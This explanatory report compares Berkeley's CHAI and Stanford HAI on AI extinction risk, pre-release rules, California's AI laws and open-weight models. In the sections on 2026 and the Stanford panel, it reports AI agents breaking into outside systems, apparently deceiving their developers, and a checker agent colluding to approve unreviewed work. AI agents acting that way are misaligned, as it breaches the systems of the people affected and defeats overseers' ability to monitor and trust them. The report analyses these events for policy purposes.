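CHAI's record supports both sides. Nine years passed between the first paper on assistance games and an assistant that could help someone build a house in Minecraft, so researchers who waited for an emergency would have had little to offer. Meanwhile, though, companies built their most capable systems by a different method. Researchers who start early have to guess what the machines will be like, and some of their work may not apply.

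Preparing laws and institutions depends less on such guesses. Russell said he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development because the technology was moving fast, governments "tend to move very slowly", and a pause would let regulation catch up (quoted in Sharma, 2025). A government that already had trained inspectors and a legal right to examine AI systems could use them whether the system turned out to be a language model or something else. It could also use many of the same powers against a biased loan system, which makes this the easiest kind of early work to defend to someone who shares Li's priorities.

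### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Häggström's two preliminary studies gave some evidence against the distraction complaint. Hoes and Gilardi have since tested it directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and registered their hypotheses in advance.

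Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened. Not every study included all three ratings.

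The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings among people who read existential headlines. The adjusted P-value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

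| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates go in the opposite direction from the one the complaint predicts, though only the first is statistically clear. The exception is in the second study, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. Biased software may simply look less serious to someone who has just read about existential threats. The effect did not reappear in the third study,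 which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than the flat denial in their title.

Participants also agreed with Li's ranking to some extent. In the third study, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading the alarming headlines. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if existential harms include human extinction. But a ten-point scale can't show that one outcome is thousands of times worse than another, so these ratings aren't much of a guide to what people would choose if they had to.

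The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Suppose a regulator moves four of its ten inspectors from loan systems to testing advanced models. That leaves six on loans, however worried the public still is about bias. A government could avoid this trade-off by hiring four more inspectors, but whether it would is a budget question that surveys of newspaper readers can't answer.

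*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses, premise by premise, the argument that talk of extinction distracts from immediate concerns, and considers politics as well as public opinion. It finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. That is reassuring, though attention might have grown faster without the competition. Noema's essay also accepts that discussing rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers to AI safety, but warns that such an emotive subject may backfire.

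Distraction is therefore the weakest of the four reasons for giving extinction little weight. Li's priorities don't depend on it, since she can consider present harms more important without objecting to others working on control.

### Who signed the open letters

Public letters are an imperfect guide to where researchers stand. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* divided the camps in March 2023 by calling for a pause. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, called for much less. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A researcher could easily sign the statement and still think the pause was a bad idea.

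The table gives some of the better-known signatories from Berkeley and Stanford. It is a selection, not a full list.

| Signatory | University | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Pause letter and extinction statement |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Extinction statement |
| Martin Hellman | Stanford | Extinction statement |
| Diyi Yang | Stanford | Extinction statement |

Dragan co-wrote the first papers on assistance games and the off switch, so her signature is no surprise. Hellman is a cryptographer, and Yang is a computer scientist affiliated with Stanford HAI. Their signatures show that Stanford had no single view. *Big bang, low bar*, the published version of Price's essay, cites a 2023 Washington Post article complaining that "elite schools like Stanford" had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse".

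A missing signature is weak evidence of someone's views, because the organizers may never have contacted them, or they may dislike one sentence or avoid open letters altogether. A signature is also a personal act. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, a reprint of the pause letter, lists Russell as director of Berkeley's Center for Intelligent Systems, with no mention of CHAI. The letter was also partly about harms on Li's list, since it mentions the political disruption that AI will cause, "especially to democracy".

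### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organizations' real computer systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Infobae reports that on 28 July more than 1,300 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the American government to support tools for slowing AI. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that talk of existential risk had gone mainstream by mid-September.

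The incident weakens the idea that loss of control is purely science fiction, although it was not evidence that AI will cause extinction. The checkpoint worked in one sense, since people found out and OpenAI stopped to respond. But the incident also suggests that an AI may be able to escape its developer's control for a while without being generally more capable than people, so Russell's view that several breakthroughs are still missing is less reassuring than it sounds.

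Russell responded by joking in the Financial Times that governments might eventually remember that their voters "prefer not to be dead". The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* quotes the remark and identifies him as president pro tempore of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name covers both camps' concerns. The article welcomes Amodei's call to slow down, but warns that companies may be trying to forestall regulation by offering to oversee themselves.

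Li spoke about AI's risks several times after July. In August she warned that a public backlash against AI threatened technological progress, according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI*. 小小's *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (2026), a Chinese account of her Bloomberg interview that month, reports that she thought Silicon Valley should examine its own part in people's fear.

Fei-Fei Li's clearest statement on existential risk came on 22 September, in a Bloomberg television interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarizes in *李飞飞谈 AI 安全*. She said that the risk ultimately depends on how people choose to develop, govern and use AI, and compared AI with electricity, steam engines and modern transport. She said that people must keep control, and that independent bodies and the public sector, including universities, should help set the standards for evaluating AI because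 companies' own tests are no substitute. On the same day, Donald Trump told the United Nations that the existential threat from AI was a hoax.

This position is softer than the one Li took in 2024. She no longer seems to treat the subject as science fiction, and Russell could support her demand for outside evaluators. The comparison with steam engines shows that they still differ, because Li treats control as a responsibility that people have and might neglect, while Russell thinks people may lose the ability to exercise it.

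Her later remarks were about other things. In a podcast published in October (凤凰网, *AMD李飞飞首次发声*, 2026), she repeated her view that AI should enhance people, not replace them. She had recorded it before the chip company AMD agreed in late September to buy World Labs, the company she co-founded, and make her its chief scientist. In November she said that war has always used the latest tools, although in 2018 she had called weaponized AI contrary to her principles (Gioino, *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, 2026). Her new employer profits when companies build more AI, which is a reason to read her reassurances with some care, but not to think them false.

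### The September panel at Stanford HAI

Stanford HAI devoted the first event in a new series to whether anyone can slow AI down. Its account of the discussion, *Can AI Be Slowed Down*, is dated 22 September 2026. Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, moderated. The speakers were Diyi Yang; Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist and HAI senior fellow; and Rob Reich, a political scientist who is a senior fellow and associate director of HAI.

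Yang said of the July incident that researchers had already documented models exploiting shortcuts to satisfy an objective, but that the scale and complexity of the coordination stood out. Hundreds of agents had worked together for an extended period, which showed how little anyone understands the incentives behind their collective behavior. Ganguli thought that groups of interacting models are a different scientific problem from a single chatbot, because their interactions can produce new kinds of behavior. He suggested that the field may need a "new physics of agents".

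Reich was worried less by the coordination than by what looked like deliberate deception. He had read about the incident in reports by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. Given the apparent deception and the lack of a mature science for explaining how the most advanced models behave, he said, "I think we have genuine cause for concern."

Developers of the most advanced systems also control most of what an outsider would need to evaluate them. According to Infobae's account of the discussion, Reich compared this to letting students mark their own exams, and wanted governments or other third parties to do the evaluating. Yang added that using AI to evaluate AI can be circular, because models tend to rate their own output more highly. In an unpublished study of hers, one agent did a task and a second was supposed to check it, but the two colluded and the second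 approved work it hadn't reviewed. If that result holds up, a company can't make its testing independent just by adding another model.

The panel was skeptical about a kill switch. Yang asked what people would switch off, since "AI" might mean a single model, a network of agents or a system already built into a product. She pointed out that overreliance, lost skills and job disruption have no obvious switch. Ganguli considered the switch a powerful metaphor but inadequate, and wanted developers to build in safety at every stage. These objections are a useful challenge to Berkeley's off-switch game, which has one robot, one person and one switch.

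They also discussed using AI to improve the next generation of AI. Ganguli called this promising but limited, because biological brains still use far less energy and learn from much less information. He thought the critical question was whether safety would keep pace with capability. Yang said many of the improvements so far were local adjustments, not new algorithms. Reich asked what it would mean to have knowledge that no human understands.

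All three thought a general slowdown would be hard to achieve. Ganguli proposed speeding up investment in safety, security and monitoring instead, and Yang wanted more care over deployment and auditing. Reich said he wasn't sure he would take the July letter seriously if the employees who signed it hadn't thought of stopping work for a day to show how serious they were. He noted that Altman kept his job in 2023 because OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave.

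The subject matter has plainly converged. In its article, Stanford HAI asks whether AI systems can "slip beyond human control", a question typical of CHAI. There is less evidence that people have changed their minds. Yang had signed the extinction statement more than three years earlier, so her concern was not new. Reich's "genuine cause for concern" was about deception and weak science, and neither account reports him or the other panelists estimating the chance of extinction or ranking it above other harms. Yang also raised several of the social harms that Li worries about.

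Stanford HAI itself hosted a discussion and took no position. It also published an interview with Li, *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, whose summary says that existential worries "are not her priority". Some of HAI's members clearly take loss of control seriously, and its executive director thought the subject important enough to open a series with. New funding or staff positions for research on controlling advanced systems would be better evidence of a change in the institute itself.

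## What should be required before release, and whether model weights should be open

Someone who takes loss of control seriously still has to decide what developers must do about it, and when. Russell wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. Stanford HAI scholars who write about regulation have mostly asked for disclosure, outside testing, reports of failures, and rules that change as evidence comes in. Californians have argued over these approaches since 2024, with professors from both universities on each side.

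### A barrier before release

After Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow the development of the most capable AI, Russell told NDTV that slowing down was "just not the right way to think about it", since a driver who approaches a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60 still reaches it. Russell would rather ask what conditions a system must meet before release, and he thought Amodei was really asking for that too in his essay. Russell called these conditions "a barrier across the track", which developers may cross only once they have shown that their system has the necessary safety properties, as manufacturers of aircraft and medicines already must for their products.

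The barrier requires a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Without the barrier, the company may release the model unless a government can show that it is dangerous. Both rules give the same result for a model that everyone understands, but if nobody understands the model, the company can release it only without the barrier.

Russell's comparisons support a weaker standard than the word "provably" in CHAI's statement of purpose. A drug company runs trials on a limited number of patients, and regulators accept known side effects and watch for rare ones after the drug goes on sale. Li makes the same comparison with ibuprofen, so a licence of this kind might satisfy them both. But Russell told NDTV that he wants "cast-iron guarantees" against systems that could escape human control, and no drug regulator offers those. Nobody yet knows how to give such a guarantee for a large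 language model. Requiring one would keep today's leading models off the market, but Russell may not mind, since he said in February 2026 that training them on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe".

A barrier at release also comes too late to prevent some accidents. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, for example, happened during testing. To prevent that, a rule would have to cover training and testing as well. Russell says it should be impossible for the most dangerous systems to be built, "let alone deployed".

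### One in ten million

In the February speech, at a safety event in New Delhi, Russell compared the risk from AI with the risk allowed at nuclear plants. According to Mint (2026), he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He said that some AI companies publicly estimate a 10% to 20% risk of extinction, and that engineers at leading laboratories had told him 60% or 70%. He concluded that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

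The division gives smaller multiples than Russell's. A 10% risk is one million times the nuclear limit, and a 70% risk is seven million times. Even certain extinction would be 10 million times the limit, the multiple Koch attributes to Russell in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. Russell's range would fit a limit of one in 100 million and odds of 10% to 50%, so he may have mixed up two versions of the comparison.

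A bigger problem is that the nuclear limit is annual, while the extinction odds cover no stated period. The table spreads each estimate evenly over one, ten or 50 years and shows the resulting annual risk as a multiple of the nuclear limit.

| Total chance of extinction | All within one year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 105,000 | 21,000 |
| 20% | 2,000,000 | 221,000 | 45,000 |
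| 70% | 7,000,000 | 1,134,000 | 238,000 |

The multiples shrink a great deal, but the smallest is still 21,000.

Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, whereas the extinction figures are opinions about an event that has never happened. If a reactor accident requires three independent safety systems to fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of failing, the combined chance is 1 in 8 million. Engineers can test the parts and argue about whether the failures are independent. The extinction figures come from people who happened to speak to Russell, and they are not a representative sample. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who spoke on the same panel, told Mint she didn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

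Russell's multiple is therefore a poor measure of how badly AI companies are doing as engineers, but his argument can hold even if the estimates are very wrong. Suppose the 10% figure is a thousand times too high, and the real chance is one in 10,000 over ten years. The annual risk would then be about one in 100,000, still 100 times the nuclear limit. The nuclear limit also concerns a much smaller disaster. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports that Russell puts Chernobyl's death toll at around 4,000.

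No developer could show by testing alone that it had met the nuclear limit. By the rule of three, that would take about 30 million years of operation without a failure, whether by one system or added up across many running at once. The developer would have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of the system's parts, as reactor engineers do, but a language model has no parts with known failure rates. This seems to be the strongest point in the comparison. AI companies may or may not be running a risk thousands of times too high, but they can't calculate it, and in the nuclear industry that alone would be a reason to refuse a licence.

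### Rules tied to evidence

The main alternative appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) credits it to Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Yejin Choi and Daniel Ho of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, among others. A 2024 version of the proposal also named Ion Stoica and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Dan Jurafsky, Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang of Stanford. They want AI policy to be guided by evidence and to produce more of it.

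Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's appointments deletes patient records. Under an incident-reporting rule, the hospital or the developer reports this to a government agency, which may notice that five other hospitals have reported the same failure. Transparency rules let investigators see how the developer tested the agent. Outside researchers then try to reproduce the failure. A company could currently close their accounts or sue them for trying, so Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) proposes safe harbors, legal protections for people who test systems in good faith. If the researchers confirm the fault, a regulator can write a rule about it.

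Making rules in response to incident reports works well for harms that happen often and that people can recover from. The regulator avoids banning things that turn out to be harmless, and each rule addresses a fault that has actually occurred. This approach works badly for the harm Russell worries about most, because people might not recover from the first incident.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It cites an article by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz titled *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors think governments should first require companies to help produce evidence, which is close to what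 the Stanford and Berkeley group wants.

The remaining disagreement is about what should happen in the meantime. Evidence can come from a model's attempt to escape during a test as well as from a disaster. Someone who favors evidence-based policy could take the July 2026 break-in as grounds for much stricter rules, while Russell wanted strict rules before it happened.

### SB 1047

In 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to carry out a full shutdown, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026) explains that the shutdown duty applied to models the company directly controlled,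 which would leave out copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill also dealt with liability. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* lists four conditions, all of which had to hold before a developer was financially responsible for damage:

- The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain weapons, cyberattacks or crimes that it carried out by itself, or an equally grave harm.
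- Training it took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was beyond any model at the time.
- A search engine, a weak AI model or public information could not have done the same harm in its place.
- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

Russell supported the bill, although it was far weaker than his barrier. On 7 August 2024 he signed *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* with two winners of computing's Turing Award and a Harvard law professor. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) call the bill "the bare minimum". They stress that a company would assess its own risks and would not need a licence or a government's permission to train or release a model. They also complain that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe face fewer rules than sandwich shops, a comparison the state senator Chris Cabaldon was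 still making two years later.

Li opposed the bill in Fortune the same month. She called it well-meaning but argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, discourage companies from sharing models openly, and hurt universities and small companies that depend on shared models. She also objected that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

Berkeley faculty were divided over the bill, which Russell supported. The first three signatures on the *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it came from the Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", which he considered essential to research, including research on safety. The list reached 228 entries, including a few duplicates, and many of the signatories worked for start-ups or investors. The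 academics who signed in support of the bill included Russell's Berkeley colleagues Bin Yu, Hany Farid and AnnaLee Saxenian, as well as Paul Edwards, who co-directed the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and four Stanford doctoral students.

Gonzalez was probably right that the bill would have made some companies more reluctant to publish their models. The bill's academic supporters accepted that it might, and said this "would not be a bad thing". But "kill" seems too strong, given the four conditions. A company that took reasonable care would not have been liable, nor would one whose model added nothing to what a search engine could do. The main uncertainty was what a court would count as reasonable care by a company whose model anyone could download and alter.

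### The veto, the report and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, his reasons included that the bill might stifle innovation and that it exempted smaller models, which could also be dangerous. In a 29 September statement from the California Governor's Office (2024), Li said Stanford HAI looked forward to continuing its partnership with the state.

Newsom then asked for expert advice. Li, Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who was then running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the expert group. They released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. It lists Gonzalez, who had opposed the bill, and Berkeley's Dawn Song among its contributors. Stanford's Ho and Liang also worked on it. All of them took part as individuals,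 not as representatives of their universities.

The report recommended most of the measures in the Science article, including transparency, independent evaluation, safe harbors and protection for whistleblowers. Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report For AI Governance* adds that developers would have to report incidents, while users could do so voluntarily. The risks the report lists include systems that operate beyond human control, bias, job losses and environmental damage.

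The report also takes up Newsom's complaint about smaller models. SB 1047 would have regulated models based on how much computing power and money went into training them. A $90 million model that was good at breaking into computers would have escaped the law, while a $110 million model that only translated documents would not. The report calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and describes three other bases for a threshold: the size of the company, the model's test results, or the model's effects, such as how many people use it.

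CalMatters reported that Wiener praised the draft and said it might influence his next bill. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the law requires developers of large models to publish frameworks explaining how they assess catastrophic risk and manage safety incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk as involving 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

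Russell's side got a law, SB 53, that is specifically about catastrophes and places binding duties on large developers. It lost SB 1047's shutdown requirement and liability rule, and was far from getting a barrier before release. Li's side got a law based mainly on disclosure, without the provisions that had worried people who publish models openly. But SB 53 doesn't address Li's complaint that SB 1047 ignored bias and deepfakes, because it doesn't cover them either.

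### What California has done since

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 September, after the break-ins by AI agents, he ordered state agencies to put both into effect faster.

In the same order, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state could strengthen its safety laws. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), he told them to consider a shutdown mechanism that outsiders would continually test, and auditors stationed inside companies. He also asked them to add loss-of-control incidents, such as the July break-in, to the incidents that companies must report. He had vetoed a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

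The panel's four members were Rob Reich of Stanford, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, and Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer. Nelson's name is also on the 2024 proposal for evidence-based policy. The panel's recommendations of 18 November go well beyond SB 53. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

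Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that this could matter because auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them.

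Requiring companies to meet the state's standards before releasing a model would come close to Russell's barrier. But the recommendations are not law, and legislators don't return until December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, says he will move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, responded for the company and welcomed the attention to independent evaluation.

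The panel considered only catastrophic risk, leaving out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. This is surprising because the group included an associate director of Stanford HAI. Its members argue that learning to test for catastrophic risks will make it easier to test for other harms. Some skills should carry over, such as gaining access to a model and recording its behavior, but an auditor who can tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon may not know how to find bias in a hiring decision.

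### What open weights add to a risk

The strongest objections to SB 1047 came from people who work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A downloaded model is useful to researchers and small companies because they can run it without relying on the developer. For the same reason, the developer can't withdraw it or stop someone from removing its safeguards.

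Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to judge such releases in a 2024 paper that has its own page at the institute, Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask about marginal risk, or how much harm open models add beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Their method has six steps. Applied to a criminal gang that uses an open model to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, it runs as follows:

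1. *Identify the threat.* The gang has moderate skills and wants money. It would use the model to find flaws in the hospital's software and write code to exploit them.
2. *Estimate the existing risk.* Gangs already hold hospitals to ransom, using stolen passwords and tools they can buy.
3. *List the existing defences.* Hospitals can repair known flaws, keep backups and watch for intruders, and the police can sometimes trace the payments.
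4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Someone needs to compare how often such gangs succeed with the open model and without it. A high success rate with the model proves little if the gang does nearly as well using other tools.
5. *Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk.* The hospital's software supplier could use the same model to find the flaws first, though many hospitals are slow to install repairs.
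6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The answer might change if models improve quickly, or if the gang could get the same help from a closed model by lying about its purpose.

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two years later, the Hugging Face incident provided some evidence for the fifth step. *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, reports that the company first tried to deal with the intrusion using closed models from leading American laboratories and, when that failed, used a Chinese open-weight model to help analyze and contain the attack. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, so the incident is little evidence of what a criminal could do with an open model.

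The idea of marginal risk is also used outside Stanford. Russell supported SB 1047, whose third condition was a marginal-risk test, that no one could have done the same harm with a search engine or a weak model.

How risky a new open model looks depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a gang has a 1% chance of success, and each of ten new open models raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. The first raises it to 1.1%, which seems too small an increase to regulate, and each later release looks just as harmless compared with the one before. After ten releases, the chance is about 2.6%. SB 1047 partly avoided this problem by comparing a model with a weak one instead of the best one already available.

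### A lock in the chip

In November 2026 Russell warned that open-weight models might become capable enough within a year that releasing them would be like giving weapons to billions of people. *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview by ERR Novaator, summarizes his view that people could remove the safeguards and use the models to make biological weapons, for example. He doesn't object to openness in general, and accepts that open-source software is often more secure than what large companies sell.

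His example is harder to defend against than the ransom attack. A supplier can repair its software within hours of finding a flaw, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. The same model could therefore pose a low marginal risk for one misuse and an unacceptable one for another. Russell's timing is also plausible for cyberattacks. Closed models have already demonstrated their abilities there, and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) describes two new Chinese open models as edging closer to the best American ones. Whether models can provide the laboratory skills needed for a biological weapon is less certain.

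Since nobody can stop software from spreading, Russell thinks the only solution is in the hardware. Manufacturers would build computer chips with a lock that users couldn't remove and that would control dangerous systems. This would extend his barrier to models already beyond their developer's reach. But chips already in use have no such lock, and every major chip-making country would have to cooperate. The chips would also have to recognize dangerous models that someone had altered to look harmless. And whoever decided what counts as dangerous, whether a government or a few companies, would control what everyone else's computers may run.

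Landay worries about that sort of control. In August he argued that open weights are not open enough, because people can run the model but can't see what its developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does. "That's not an open model", he said. "That's open distribution." He wants developers to release the code and either the training data or a thorough account of it. Outsiders could then check how fairly a model represents different groups and, presumably, look for dangerous material in its training data.

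In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because it could carry out cyberattacks, then lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. Russell cited the suspension to Gilman as a sign that governments might act, while Landay saw a warning that people who depend on a closed model can lose it overnight in a trade dispute. Both could be right, since a government can withdraw a closed model whether it is dangerous or useful, but could not withdraw an open-weight one.

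*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers may release more of a model as they show it to be safer. This applies Russell's burden of proof to openness and still allows Landay's full release of safer models. The compromise needs an agreed test of safety, however, and the paper finds no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

Stanford HAI's members disagree about these questions. Ganguli signed the letter against SB 1047 and called open source "the life blood of innovation" on the internet and in computer security. He asked the governor to regulate particular uses of AI and not to make people afraid to release open models. Reich has concentrated on developers' duties and on giving the state power to stop a dangerous model. Jefferson Public Radio's account of his panel's recommendations doesn't mention open weights, so it isn't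 evidence that he wants to ban them. But one recommendation would require developers of large systems to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and a company that had published its weights could shut down only its own copies.

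## What each university houses and who pays for it

The leaders of Stanford HAI include an applied physicist, a political scientist, a radiologist and a professor of music, and they probably don't all agree about open weights. CHAI is much smaller and has a more definite purpose, and its people have more in common, though about a third of them work on subjects that few people would consider AI safety.

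### CHAI's people by subject

CHAI's *Our People* lists ten faculty, six researchers and seven research fellows, most with a short description of their research. This report's author sorted them for the table, placing each person once, under the main subject of their entry. Paria Rashidinejad's entry names no subject, so her placement is based on her papers on reinforcement learning, which *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) lists among the center's publications.

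| Subject | Faculty | Researchers | Research fellows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, training and controlling AI systems | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Society, health, media and policy | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Human thinking | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the 13 who build or control AI systems work on learning, planning or robotics. Anca Dragan designs robots that account for the people around them. Ben Plaut studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs, which he thinks explains many safety failures. Michael Cohen has identified conditions under which advanced planning agents could be expected to escape human control. His entry is the only one of the 23 that describes research on preventing extinction.

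Emma Pierson develops machine-learning methods for studying inequality and health care. Serina Chang combines AI with social science and public health, and Brian Judge, a political scientist, studies AI governance and what it means for the global political economy. Jonathan Stray, who ran the six-month ranking experiment, is part of the same group. The two psychologists, Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo, study how people learn and reason. CHAI needs that understanding if machines are to infer preferences from behavior.

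Some of these placements are debatable. Ian Baker counts under society and media because he is an engineer on Stray's team, but he describes his goal as bringing better software engineering to alignment research. Some entries are also years old. Lombrozo's lists her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

Counting names is also a poor way to judge how CHAI spends its money, because Pierson and Chang are Berkeley professors with other affiliations, and CHAI may pay for little of their research. Russell's postdocs and doctoral students work mostly on reinforcement learning, human-AI cooperation and safety.

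The center's affiliates, who have looser ties to it, are even more varied. Moritz Hardt co-founded a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, and Rediet Abebe studies algorithms with a focus on equity and justice. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised Newsom in November 2026, is an affiliate, and so is Cuéllar, who co-led the state's 2025 report. Russell has also directed Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public since 2022.

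Two workshops that year suggest how CHAI fits these subjects together. In October, 51 people met in Berkeley to plan research on provably safe AI, at the first CHAI workshop to receive government money. A companion online workshop covered ethical principles, human-centered design and governance. Russell and his staff call the two complementary because the Berkeley group sought ways to build systems that could carry out what the designers decided. An ethicist might object that this leaves ethicists writing specifications for engineers. Landay's question about building better public transit instead would fit this arrangement only if the designers were free to decide that nobody should build the system.

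### Stanford HAI's leaders and grants

Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* lists 27 professors as directors, senior fellows or associate directors. It gives their posts but not their research interests, so this count, which is again the author's own, is based on the discipline of each person's main academic post.

| Discipline | Professors |
|---|---|
| Computing, engineering and mathematics | 12 |
| Social science, law and business | 7 |
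| Natural science and medicine | 5 |
| Humanities and arts | 3 |

This rule understates how many of them study society. Michael Bernstein, who designs and studies social technologies, is counted under computing. Melissa Valentine studies how algorithms change work and organizations, but her department puts her under engineering. CHAI's table goes by subject, so readers can't compare the two line by line.

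The rule also hides the people who work on safety. When Stanford HAI (2025) announced six new senior fellows in February 2025, Landay named AI safety among the fields of the institute's 22 senior fellows. He may have been thinking of two of the six. Mykel Kochenderfer helped create an international standard for preventing aircraft collisions and develops algorithms for decisions under uncertainty. Dorsa Sadigh builds robots that learn from people, which is close to Russell's third principle. The similarity reflects her time at Berkeley, where she earned her doctorate, and CHAI lists her among its alumni.

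Vael Gates, who helped with CHAI's research on solving assistance games, also moved from Berkeley to Stanford. Gates took a postdoctoral post at HAI and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and planned an ethnography of AI researchers.

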